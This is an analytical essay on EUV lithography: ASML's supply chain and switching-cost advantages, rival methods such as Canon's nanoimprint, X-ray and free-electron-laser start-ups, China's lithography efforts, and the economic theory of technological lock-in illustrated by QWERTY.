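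The timing only weakly supports the idea that the 2012 investment was decisive. Usable power rose fivefold between 2011 and 2013, before much of that money could have had an effect, and took another four years to rise fivefold again. The comparison is rough because the 2011 figure is for customers' machines and the later ones are for development sources. The money may have mattered more for the work of turning a laboratory source into a product, such as improving collectors and uptime.

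EUV's room to improve explains why the spending eventually worked, but not why chipmakers kept spending when every forecast had been wrong. They could not know in 2005 or even 2012 that the light source would reach 250 W, but they did know that electron projection was no longer an option and that multiple patterning was adding masks and process steps with each generation. Commitment alone was also not enough, since IBM had reportedly spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography without putting it into volume production. Nanoimprint would be the most useful comparison, because it too was improving quickly when a large company took it over, but it never had customers who would pay for a decade of missed targets.

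## What protects extreme ultraviolet from competitors today

In 2019 the industry had only just stopped asking whether EUV would ever be ready, but by 2026 chipmakers could not buy as many EUV machines as they wanted. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 machines with an NA of 0.33. It planned to raise this by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. By October it expected demand to exceed even these numbers, mainly because its customers expected firms to invest heavily in AI, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

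ASML still sells far more DUV machines than EUV ones, but EUV machines brought in €11.6 billion in 2025, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, more than a third of the company's total sales. In January, ASML (2026) reported sales of 300 new lithography machines of all kinds in 2025, and it sold another 266 in the first nine months of 2026.

### The machines and their buyers

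The main EUV model, the NXE:3800E, is specified at 220 wafers an hour, though ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, puts it at 230. Its successor, due in 2027, should reach 260, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

The throughput formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much stronger the light source has become. At a dose of 30 mJ/cm², the 250 W source of 2018 would need 21 seconds to expose one wafer, but 220 wafers an hour leaves only 16.4 seconds for exposure and everything else. If the machine still exposes for 60% of the time, its source must deliver about 540 W:

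177 × 30 / (0.6 × 16.4) = 540 W

The true figure could differ because better optics would also speed up exposure. VerWey cited a reported price of $350 million as of 2023 but did not specify the model.

The newer 0.55 NA machine, the EXE:5200B, handles 175 wafers an hour, 60% more than its predecessor. Customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on 0.55 NA machines by the end of 2025, and more than 1.35 million by September 2026. Intel uses them for certain layers of its Panther Lake processors. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel has qualified both these and older machines for those layers, with matching yields. Because the older machines can do the same job, Panther Lake is better evidence that the new ones are reliable than that Intel needs them.

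Other chipmakers are mostly waiting to adopt the 0.55 NA machines. In its 2025 report, ASML expected the machines to start supporting high-volume manufacturing in 2027, and Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), an investor-call transcript, put larger shipments at 2028 or later. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines of either kind because the Dutch government blocks their sale on security grounds. ASML plans to build both kinds on a common platform early in the next decade, which would let one development effort serve both.

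### Suppliers a rival would need

An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts. VerWey writes that they come from 5,000 suppliers and that ASML reportedly makes only 15% of the machine itself. That supplier count is probably too high for one machine, since ASML counted 5,100 suppliers for the whole company in 2025.

The few parts with hardly any alternative source matter more than the total. VerWey lists only Zeiss and Berliner Glas, which ASML owns, as mirror suppliers. For the light source, he lists Trumpf and Cymer, which ASML also owns, as suppliers of the lasers, and only the Dutch firm VDL for the vessel. A rival would have to persuade Zeiss to supply it while ASML was asking for more mirrors every year. Otherwise, it would have to pay another optics company to learn to shape and measure mirrors to within a fraction of an atom's width, before either company knew whether the machine would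 sell.

This dependence on outside firms also makes ASML vulnerable. It cannot expand faster than its slowest essential supplier, and other companies own much of the knowledge behind the machine. A rich enough rival might win those companies over.

ASML's income helps it stay ahead. In 2025 it spent €4.7 billion on research and development across all its products, more than the estimated $2.8 billion it had put into developing EUV alone. Part of the 2025 spending went to the next EUV models and part to improving machines already in factories, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*.

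### Masks, resists and software

The layered coating on EUV masks and mirrors reflects well only near 13.5 nm, so a machine that used a very different wavelength would need new mirrors and mask blanks. It would also need new mask inspection equipment, and new resists because a material's absorption changes with wavelength. Imprint and electron-beam methods would make even less use of what EUV's suppliers have learned.

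However, these products protect EUV as a method more than they protect ASML. VerWey lists two makers of mask blanks, seven of resist, and two of pellicles besides ASML. These suppliers could sell the same products for use with another company's 13.5 nm machine, so a second EUV maker would have to build the machine but not a new supply industry.

Software ties a chipmaker more closely to a particular type of machine. According to ASML, the quantity that matters is edge placement error, the distance between where a feature's edge should be and where it is. It combines overlay error with line-width error. If a line is 2 nm too wide and is centered 2 nm too far to the right, its right edge is 3 nm out of place and its left edge 1 nm.

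Chipmakers reduce these errors with software that predicts how the machine, mask and resist will distort a pattern. Engineers can then choose better machine settings or alter the mask so that the distortions largely cancel. They also write design rules that forbid shapes that print badly. During production, they use measurements of finished wafers to correct the settings, and ASML's machines can adjust the exposure chip by chip.

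The model and corrections are based on measurements of particular equipment. A rival machine could have smaller errors and still print worse at first, because the corrections were made for the existing machine's errors. Engineers would have to measure the new machine's output, refit the model and perhaps order new masks. A wholly different method could also require new design rules, which chipmakers settle about two years before production. A rival therefore has a much better chance while a chipmaker is planning a new generation than once a product is in production.

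### Matching the machines already installed

A factory has a similar problem when it prints the layers of one chip on different machines. Every machine shifts parts of the pattern slightly, and these shifts are mostly stable over time. Two layers printed on the same machine have the same shifts and line up, but when different machines print them, the difference between the machines' shifts becomes overlay error.

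Suppose a factory's old machine moves a certain point 3 nm to the right, a second machine of the same make moves it 2.5 nm to the right, and a rival's machine moves it 1 nm to the left:

| First layer | Second layer | Overlay error at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine | Old machine | 0 nm |
| Old machine | Second machine of the same make | 0.5 nm |
| Old machine | Rival's machine | 4 nm |
| Rival's machine | Rival's machine | 0 nm |

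The rival's machine is the most accurate of the three, but it gives the worst result when combined with the old one. Engineers can measure the difference and adjust the machines to remove much of it, but that takes time and test wafers, and some distortions are too complicated for the controls to correct. Makers may therefore quote one overlay figure for a machine aligned with its own earlier layers and another for two machines matched to each other.

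ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still working. It designs its immersion machines to work alongside its EUV machines on the same chip, and its new models also have to match the older ones, as Intel's 0.55 NA machines did. ASML also sells upgrades that increase the output of installed machines, so chipmakers can add capacity without adding another maker's machine. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before.

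### The learning curve

A manufacturer usually gets cheaper or better at making a product as it makes more of it. The standard formula assumes that each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by the same percentage:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − s)

C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, C(1) the cost of the first, and s the saving per doubling. With a saving of 20%, b is 0.32. If a newcomer has built one-hundredth as many machines as the leader, it is 6.6 doublings behind, and each of its machines costs 100^0.32, or about 4.4 times as much. The result depends heavily on the saving:

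| Leader's cumulative output | 10% saving per doubling | 20% saving | 30% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the newcomer's | 1.4 times the cost | 2.1 times | 3.3 times |
| 100 times the newcomer's | 2.0 times | 4.4 times | 10.7 times |

The cost gap closes quickly if the newcomer can sell its early machines. Suppose the leader has built 400 and adds 80 a year, while the newcomer has built 4 and adds 40 a year. After five years the totals are 800 and 204. If each doubling of total output cuts cost by 20%, the newcomer's cost falls from 4.4 times the leader's to about 1.6 times. For most of that time, the newcomer would have to sell at a loss or find a customer or government willing to pay far more.

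The formula also leaves out the experience that spreads between firms when engineers change jobs and suppliers apply what they learn from one customer to their work for another. A newcomer with a simpler design might start from a much lower first-unit cost. The 4.4 therefore illustrates how large the disadvantage could be, and nobody has measured the disadvantage for EUV.

### What the public figures show

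EUV machines have improved with use. Their uptime and throughput have risen, and ASML has cut the energy needed to expose a wafer by 57% since 2018.

Some of this experience, which a new competitor would lack, seems to have carried over to the 0.55 NA machines. They reached 84% uptime in September 2026, after customers had exposed about 1.35 million wafers on them. The 0.33 NA sources were available just over 85% of the time in 2019, when EUV machines had exposed about 4.5 million wafers. The comparison is rough and probably unfair to the newer machine, because the 2019 figure covers only the light source and the 2026 figure covers the whole machine. Fouquet said that several customers found the 0.55 NA machine more mature than its predecessor had been at the same stage.

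Costs are much harder to assess because there is no public record of what successive EUV machines cost to build. ASML's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, rose from 52.8% in 2025 to 57.5% in the third quarter of 2026, but it covers the whole company and depends on prices and on sales of upgrades.

Buyers may not have received the savings. Fouquet said more makers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, adopted EUV because the cost per exposure fell. Yet ASML raised the price of its latest 0.33 NA machine in proportion to its output, according to Equibles, so the purchase cost per wafer stayed the same. Any saving must come from elsewhere, such as energy, floor space or uptime. For example, raising uptime from 70% to 90% would cut the machine cost per exposure by 22%.

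Even good cost data would not show how much of the improvement came from making and running more machines, because ASML was also spending billions on research at the same time. A rival with the same budget might have improved quickly with far fewer machines in use.

### Better machines or costly switching

One way to separate real performance from switching costs is to imagine a chipmaker with an empty factory, no unfinished designs and no installed machines. Whatever still leads it to choose ASML reflects what the machines and their supporting products can do:

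| Advantage | Matters in an empty factory | Protects against another EUV maker | Protects against a different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, overlay and uptime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suppliers of mirrors and light sources | Yes, through better machines | Yes | Partly |
| Masks, resists and inspection for 13.5 nm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Experience in building machines | Yes, through cost and reliability | Yes | Partly |
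| Software and rules fitted to known errors | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Matching with installed machines | No | Yes | Yes |

ASML would still have most of its advantages if a chipmaker were equipping an empty factory, because no other company sells an EUV machine. Matching is the clearest case of a pure switching cost, since it would favour Canon just as strongly in a factory full of Canon machines. Software is partly a switching cost, because tested models are useful to any buyer but an existing customer would pay extra to replace them. The table separates today's advantages but doesn't show how they arose, and real performance advantages can also result from earlier investment.

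### Canon's new scanners as a test

Switching costs are hard to observe in EUV because there is no rival machine to switch to. Canon's two new DUV scanners are a better test because they use ordinary light, masks and resists, so a buyer does not have to wait for a new supply chain.

*佳能发售KrF半导体光刻机“FPA-6400ES6a” 实现高生产率和业界高水平套刻精度* (辛, 2026) reports that Canon's FPA-6400ES6a scanner, which uses 248 nm light from a krypton fluoride (KrF) laser, exposes 400 wafers an hour with an overlay error of 4.0 nm. Canon measured the throughput with 96 fields on a 300 mm wafer. Its previous KrF scanner, from 2012, exposed just over 300 wafers an hour. The new machine can also flatten wafers that bend by up to 700 µm, which is useful for chips with many stacked layers.

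Canon's new scanner is as fast as ASML's NXT:870B, which began shipping in 2025. Its overlay is harder to compare because, as 王 (2026) notes in *佳能新光刻机，挑战ASML？*, Canon has not said whether its 4.0 nm figure applies to a single machine or to several matched ones. An older ASML model already achieved 3.5 nm as a single machine, so 4.0 nm would not be a leading result on that basis. It would be much more impressive for matched machines, but it still would not show how well Canon's scanner matches ASML's. A factory would have to test that itself. Matching ASML's KrF machines to its immersion machines takes less work because they share some of their platform and wafer stages.

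The second scanner, the FPA-6300AS6, is a less useful test of switching costs. It uses 193 nm light without water and has an NA of 0.93, so its single-exposure limit is 52 nm. It is Canon's first machine of this kind in 24 years, and 辛 (2026) reported in *时隔24年，佳能再次推出ArF干式半导体光刻机新产品 以丰富产品阵容满足半导体制造多样化需求* that Canon would take orders from early December 2026. Besides memory chips, Canon is aiming it at sensors and power devices, and at wafers of unusual size or thickness. Some factories in those markets may have no ASML machines to match, so strong sales there would be weak evidence about switching costs.

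Sales of the KrF scanner will also be hard to interpret. Canon has not announced a price, and a low one could offset the cost of matching. Weak sales could also reflect poorer service or reliability. The most informative sale would be to a memory maker that already runs ASML machines and uses Canon's scanner for layers that must align closely with those printed on the ASML machines.

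## Nanoimprint, X-ray and other challengers since 2019

Canon's new scanners add to the older part of its range, but it still relies on nanoimprint for the finest lines. In October 2023 it put its production machine on general sale as the FPA-1200NZ2C, almost ten years after agreeing to buy Molecular Imprints. Canon said the machine could print lines 14 nm wide, fine enough for the generation of chips called 5 nm, and that better templates would bring this down to 10 nm. In September 2024 it shipped one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium in Austin, where the University of Texas group had developed the method.

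In 2025, Koch and Patel wrote that nanoimprint was the only technology Canon had planned beyond KrF scanners, and called it the wrong bet. Canon has since hedged by returning to 193 nm light, although 辛 reports that nanoimprint is still in Canon's product range.

### A cheap machine with short-lived templates

Koch and Patel estimate that one station takes about 1.3 seconds to imprint a field and handles at most 25 wafers an hour, so a cluster of four handles at most 100. An EUV machine handles 220 but probably costs ten times as much as the cluster. Canon also claims 90% lower power use, which would mean about 100 kilowatts, compared with more than 1,000 for an EUV machine. The cluster prints fewer wafers an hour, so the saving per wafer would be a little smaller, at just under 80% (1 kilowatt-hour instead of at least 4.5).

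The saving on the machine limits what the templates can cost. Suppose an EUV machine costs $250 million and a nanoimprint cluster $25 million, and each runs 90% of the time for five years. The machine cost per wafer is about $29 for one EUV layer and a little over $6 for one nanoimprint layer, a difference of about $22. If a template lasts 50 wafers, as Koch and Patel reported from customers' trials, it must cost less than $1,100 to preserve any saving. If it lasts 500, which is closer to Canon's claim, it can cost up to $11,000. This leaves out the cost of the EUV mask, but a photolithography mask can print well over 100,000 wafers.

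At 50 wafers per template, the cluster would wear out 48 templates a day. Inspecting a template takes about as long as a station takes to wear one out, so each station would need its own inspection machine. Koch and Patel calculated that equipping one modern factory this way would take roughly a year's worldwide output of those machines. A factory would more likely inspect the master template and only a sample of the copies, but finding out how many to sample could take months or years of running test wafers.

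Koch and Patel put Canon's overlay error at about four times what advanced chips need. They gave Canon's specification as under 4 nm, while ASML's 0.33 NA machine achieves 0.9 nm. Part of the gap comes from the design of Canon's machine. ASML's scanners have two wafer stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing the other. Canon's stations have one stage and read only the marks at each field's corners, while ASML's machines read about ten times as many. Canon might have to redesign its machine to catch up.

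A Chinese business report, 虎嗅网's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备* (2026), gives a much better overlay figure of 1.8 nm for the same Canon machine, but does not explain how Canon measured it. Even an error of 1.8 nm would be twice ASML's.

Van Gerven (2025), in *Nanoimprint lithography won't compete with EUV anytime soon*, came to the same conclusion, but he relied on Koch and Patel's analysis, so the two articles are not independent evidence. He added that ASML hopes to reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour within a few years, and that Canon wanted to be selling 10 to 20 nanoimprint machines a year in two to four years. Twenty nanoimprint clusters would print about as many wafers as nine of today's EUV machines, while ASML had the capacity to build about 65 EUV machines in 2026.

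### One layer at a time

Canon claims less for nanoimprint than the headlines about replacing EUV suggest. Hiroaki Takeishi, then head of its industrial business, told the Financial Times in early 2024 that he expected nanoimprint to create new demand, not to overtake EUV. A factory can adopt it for a single layer, because the etching and deposition that follow don't depend on how the pattern was made. One imprint can also form features of several depths, which might replace more than one exposure. Memory makers are still the natural customers, since their chips tolerate more faults.

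Kioxia and Micron have both tried Canon's nanoimprint machine, either in their own research factories or by having Canon process wafers. Both would benefit from a cheap alternative to EUV, which makes their complaints more convincing. Koch and Patel quoted customers' conference talks from the previous two years, including the remark that "Defects are the biggest weakness for nanoimprint". The customers also suggested that rough edges on the master template would force them to use spacer patterning for features below 20 nm. Nanoimprint would then lose much of its appeal, which is that it prints very fine lines in one step.

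虎嗅网 also reports that SK Hynix is evaluating the technology. It cites a consultancy's claim that Samsung used nanoimprint in 2020 to mass-produce 176-layer flash memory, but the same article describes Samsung's earlier work as internal testing, and no other evidence supports the claim. As of December 2026, no chipmaker is publicly known to sell advanced chips made with Canon's machine. In September, the Japanese business magazine FACTA still described nanoimprint as the test of Canon's future growth.

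Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), which makes the templates, has developed one with 10 nm lines for logic chips of the 1.4 nm generation and plans to mass-produce it in 2027. The company's sales target for the 2030 financial year is ¥4 billion, or about $25 million. Factories could pay at most $22 per wafer for templates without losing the saving on the machine. At that price, $25 million would cover about 1.1 million wafers a year, while a single EUV machine can expose 1.7 million. At $5 per wafer, it would cover the output of about three EUV machines. DNP therefore seems to be planning for a small market, even though the template is meant for the most advanced chips.

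### Why photonic chips are easier

The clearest recent sale was to a maker of photonic chips, rather than memory or logic chips. On 5 June 2026 the Chinese company Prinano delivered a nanoimprint machine to Litra, a Shenzhen company whose chips guide light through narrow strips called waveguides. According to 虎嗅网, Litra paid for the machine and intends to use it in place of an imported DUV scanner.

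虎嗅网 describes nanoimprint as suited to chips that need fewer than about ten aligned layers and can tolerate some leftover resist. The number of layers matters because faults accumulate. If 98% of chips survive each imprinted layer, 90% survive five layers but only 36% survive fifty. Alignment is also easier for waveguides, which are typically several hundred nanometres wide. An overlay error of 5 nm would ruin an advanced processor but shifts a 400 nm waveguide by only about 1% of its width. Template wear matters less when production runs are short. At 600 chips per wafer, even a template that lasts 50 wafers can print 30,000 chips.

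Prinano says its machine cuts the cost per chip to a tenth of the DUV method's. That is a seller's estimate for volume production, and the delivery alone does not confirm it. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, reported continuing debate about the volumes and yields nanoimprint can achieve and its value for other kinds of chip. Production is also hard to plan because nobody can yet predict when a template will fail.

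Evidence of regular sales is better for nanoimprint machines that make simpler products. Another Chinese company, Tianren, makes 30 nanoimprint machines a year and sells many of them to makers of biochips and of optics for augmented-reality glasses.

### New light for existing scanners

The American start-up xLight plans to improve on EUV by replacing only the machine's light source. It would use a free-electron laser, in which an accelerator drives electrons through a row of magnets that makes them swing from side to side and give off intense light. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, xLight would pipe EUV light to ASML scanners inside the factory. In December 2025 the US government signed a letter of intent to provide xLight with up to $150 million.

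This plan keeps ASML's scanners and the masks and resists that already work with them, so xLight does not need a new supply industry. But one breakdown could stop many scanners, a risk that had put chipmakers off free-electron lasers before. A stronger source would help most with resists that need a large dose. By the throughput formula used earlier, a 540 W source with 2017's optics needs about 20 seconds to expose a wafer at 60 mJ/cm². Doubling the power would cut that to about 10 seconds but would not change the time needed to move and swap wafers.

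### Three start-ups with new methods

Substrate, a company in San Francisco, wants to replace the scanner as well. It announced in October 2025 that it had raised $100 million and used X-rays from a particle accelerator to print features of about 12 nm. It plans to make chips in its own factories instead of selling the tool. It would not have to persuade TSMC or Intel to change their production lines, but it would have to master every other step of chipmaking. AI Futures Project calls Substrate's effort more speculative than xLight's. IBM's X-ray machines could also print fine lines, so test patterns are weak evidence that Substrate has solved the problems that stopped IBM.

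Inversion Semiconductor, also in San Francisco, is at an earlier stage. 快科技's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how a powerful laser would turn hydrogen or helium into plasma and produce fast electrons, which would give off light as they passed through magnets. The light would have a shorter wavelength than EUV and travel in a narrow beam, so the machine would need fewer mirrors to collect it. The company hopes this will make chip production 15 times faster.

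Inversion describes a source that would fire 500 million pulses a second, 10,000 times as many as ASML's. Power also depends on the energy in each pulse. To reach 540 W, ASML's source, at 50,000 pulses a second, has to supply about 11 millijoules of usable light per pulse. Inversion's would need only about 1 microjoule per pulse, but would have to sustain that for hours. Its laser, though much smaller than it once was, is still about 30 metres long, and the company says a test machine is years away. Inversion has received $500,000 from investors and shares a $750,000 government award with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Together, the two sums equal about two hours of ASML's research spending.

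The Norwegian start-up Lace proposes to print with helium atoms. A helium atom moving at 1,800 metres a second has a wavelength of about 0.06 nm, so diffraction would hardly limit the resolution. The atoms have no electric charge, so they also avoid the repulsion that blurs electron beams. However, solid material stops slow atoms, so the mask has to be a stencil with holes, as in ion projection. Lenses for neutral atoms are also much weaker than those for electrons. Lace would still have to show that it could align one layer with the next and deliver enough atoms to print wafers quickly.

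### China's copy of EUV

Chinese chipmakers have the strongest reasons to try another method, because no customer in China has ever been able to buy an EUV machine. A new method would not have to match EUV machines already in use there, and the government is willing to spend heavily. AI Futures Project puts the third phase of China's national chip fund at $48 billion, with lithography as an explicit target. That is more than twice the estimated cost of all EUV research, though the fund has to cover much more than lithography.

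China's best-known project is a copy of EUV. Potkin reported in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* (Reuters, December 2025) that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. Her anonymous sources said that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The project salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble components while a camera films each desk.

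China's EUV prototype fills most of a factory floor and produces EUV light, but by the time of the report it had not made a working chip. Its greatest weakness is the optics. Zeiss makes its EUV optics in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, and ASML owns 24.9% of that subsidiary. ASML's contracts also bar core suppliers from selling EUV parts to others. The Chinese government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

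In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put the source three to five years from mass production. The throughput formula gives about 10 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 mJ/cm², assuming all 15 W reaches a scanner with ASML's 2017 optics. ASML's customers had 10 W sources in 2011 and got 250 W sources seven years later.

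Announcements like this also have political uses. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said China might be trying to show that export controls were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that earlier rumours of Chinese success proved false, and that China made its 7 nm chips with DUV machines bought from ASML before the controls.

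AI Futures Project used ASML's history to forecast when China might reach large-scale production with its own machines. One method adds the time the world's industry needed to the date China's effort began. The other matches China's latest machine to an old ASML model and adds the time ASML needed to get from that model to large-scale production. For example, the Shenzhen prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC began 5 nm production with EUV 12 to 14 years after those machines, and the same gap would put China's large-scale production at 2037 to 2039.

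| Milestone for Chinese machines | From the industry's history | From ASML's models |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion, commercial 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, commercial 5 nm chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These dates do not conflict with the 2030 target, since a few working chips are much easier to make than a profitable product. The dates are only a starting point, because they rest almost entirely on one company's experience. China can skip mistakes that ASML made, such as using xenon before tin, and AI may speed up some of the research. But China's suppliers are weaker. Chinese firms have less than 1% of the market for resists used with 248 and 193 nm light, and have barely begun work on EUV resists.

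### What the Chinese case suggests

China is also looking for other ways to produce EUV light. Asia Times, citing Chinese media, described two teams that heat tin into plasma with solid-state lasers instead of the carbon dioxide lasers ASML uses. Other researchers make the plasma with an electric discharge, which allows a smaller and simpler source. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* notes that IMEC received a scanner with a discharge source in 2011, and that ASML chose the more complicated laser source because its higher output was worth far more to chipmakers. A third approach, associated with Tsinghua University, packs the electrons in an accelerator ring so tightly that the light waves they emit reinforce each other. It has reportedly received money for a test site.

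All of these could supply light to a scanner like ASML's. There is no sign of a comparable Chinese effort to print advanced chips by nanoimprint or with electron beams, although secrecy makes the spending hard to compare. Koch and Patel thought Japan's export rules might allow a buyer to resell a Canon nanoimprint machine to China, where the chipmaker SMIC or a Huawei affiliate might want to try it. Neither is publicly known to have tried one.

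China's choice of EUV is some evidence that EUV is the better method. If nanoimprint had lacked only money and a committed customer, China could have supplied both. The choice is weaker evidence that EUV was the best option in the 1990s. Today a newcomer can read decades of EUV research, hire people who have built the machines and take apart used ones, but it has no successful nanoimprint production line for advanced chips to learn from. A government that wanted the safest route to a working machine would therefore choose EUV even if another method could have been as good with the same investment.

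Despite the ban, Chinese factories still run on ASML's DUV machines and keep buying more of them. China provided about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. Before the controls, the factories had little use for Chinese scanners. The state-backed toolmaker SMEE sold a KrF machine for a while but dropped it for lack of interest, and its 90 nm machine has had negligible sales. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine". Without factories willing to use the machines, SMEE had little chance to find and fix their faults.

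The controls are now creating those customers. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun producing immersion machines. The technology news outlet The Information reported that the plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. In *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, James (2026) compared the five with ASML's 130 a year. Aishengna's machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that another leading Chinese DUV machine depends on Zeiss lenses.

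Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning equipment, by contrast, have sold far more since the controls began. They had much the same political support and many of the same customers, so switching costs alone cannot explain why lithography lags so far behind. Lithography machines are also harder to build. If Aishengna's scanners improve quickly once factories have to use them, that would suggest a lack of customers held back earlier Chinese models.

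## Whether the outcome was lock-in

Factories avoided Chinese scanners because of their faults, which went unfixed because so few factories used the scanners. In the 1980s the Stanford economists Paul David and Brian Arthur argued that this kind of feedback can keep an inferior technology in use even when everyone is free to choose another. Critics replied that such cases are rare and that the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, is not one of them.

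### David's keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) introduced economists to the famous case of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars carrying the letters jammed when keys were struck in quick succession, so he kept rearranging the keys. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. By the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and some newer designs had no bars to jam. The ten letters in one rival keyboard's main row could spell more than 70% of English words. Yet by about 1905 the main makers of the designs without bars were offering QWERTY too.

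David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. It then combines three conditions. First, the typist's training had to match the keyboard, which he called technical interrelatedness. Second, the system became cheaper to use as it spread, because each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers and each new machine gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY. Third, manufacturers adapted to the typists because rearranging the keys on a new machine was cheap and retraining a typist was expensive.

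David concluded that competition "drove the industry prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as evidence that it was the wrong system. The Navy tested a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in 1932, and reportedly found that typists retrained on it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

### Arthur's model

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, put the same idea into a mathematical model. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters are of two types, R and S, equally common and arriving in random order. R adopters naturally prefer A, and S adopters prefer B. Each adopter has to choose when its old machine wears out, and then keeps its choice. The payoff depends on how many others have already chosen the same technology:

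| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S adopter | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters. For an R adopter, aR and bR are what the two technologies would be worth if nobody had used them yet, and r is the value that each earlier adoption adds. The terms for S adopters work the same way. An R adopter abandons A when B pays more:

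aR + r × nA < bR + r × nB

nB − nA > (aR − bR) / r

The lead that B needs is therefore the strength of the R adopter's preference divided by the benefit of each adoption. By the same steps, an S adopter abandons B when:

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

Until the lead reaches one of these points, R adopters choose A and S adopters choose B. The lead moves up or down by one at random, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Once it is large enough to convert the other type, everyone chooses the leader and the lead can only grow. Arthur called this lock-in. If A needs a lead of LA to convert S adopters, and B needs a lead of LB to convert R adopters, then:

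chance that A wins = LB / (LA + LB)

The formula printed in the 1983 paper contains a slip, and this version follows from the switching points above.

Suppose each earlier adoption adds 1 to the payoff, and an adopter who is indifferent follows the majority:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | 10 + nA | 4 + nB |
| S adopter | 5 + nA | 8 + nB |

B needs a lead of 6 to convert R adopters, and A needs a lead of 3 to convert S adopters. A therefore has a 6/9, or two in three, chance of winning. If the first adopters arrive in the order R, R, S, R, R, A leads by 4 to 1 and wins. If they arrive as S, R and then six more S, B leads by 7 to 1 and wins.

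A is the better choice for the group because, if everyone used the same technology, an R and an S adopter together would start with 15 from A but only 12 from B. Yet B wins one time in three, solely because of the order in which adopters arrive. After B has won by 7 adopters to 1 and gained another 20, an R adopter gets 31 from B and only 11 from A, so a government that wanted to bring A back would have to offer a subsidy of 20, and more the longer it waited.

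The result depends on increasing returns. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, so a lead in such a technology tends to shrink. Where a technology improves with use, however, Arthur warned against assuming that it won because it was better, since use may have made it better. He thought steam cars might have matched petrol cars with the same development. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that the economists' usual view, that markets choose the best technology, holds only under certain conditions.

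### The critics' reply

The American economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked the keyboard story first. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's keyboard. They traced the Navy report to a group of Dvorak supporters in Vermont, as they recounted in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In the report, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak keyboards went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while another 18 who practised on QWERTY gained 28%.

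The Navy measured the two groups differently. For the Dvorak group it compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised the starting speed and by itself cut the measured gain almost in half. According to another researcher, Dvorak himself, who owned the patent, ran the experiment. Ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at about 2 to 6%, which makes it hard to believe that retraining paid for itself in ten days.

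Their second target was the theory. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divide path dependence into three degrees:

- In the first degree, early events influence the outcome, but nobody loses by it.
- In the second degree, the outcome proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- In the third degree, people knew or could have found out that an alternative was better, and had a feasible way to reach it, but did not take it.

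Only third-degree path dependence is a mistake that anyone could have avoided, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it requires very unusual conditions. In an example of Arthur's, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B improves faster and is better once it has more than about thirty users. Arthur expected adopters to choose A one after another. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that adopters will all choose B if they know these figures and the early ones share in the later gains.

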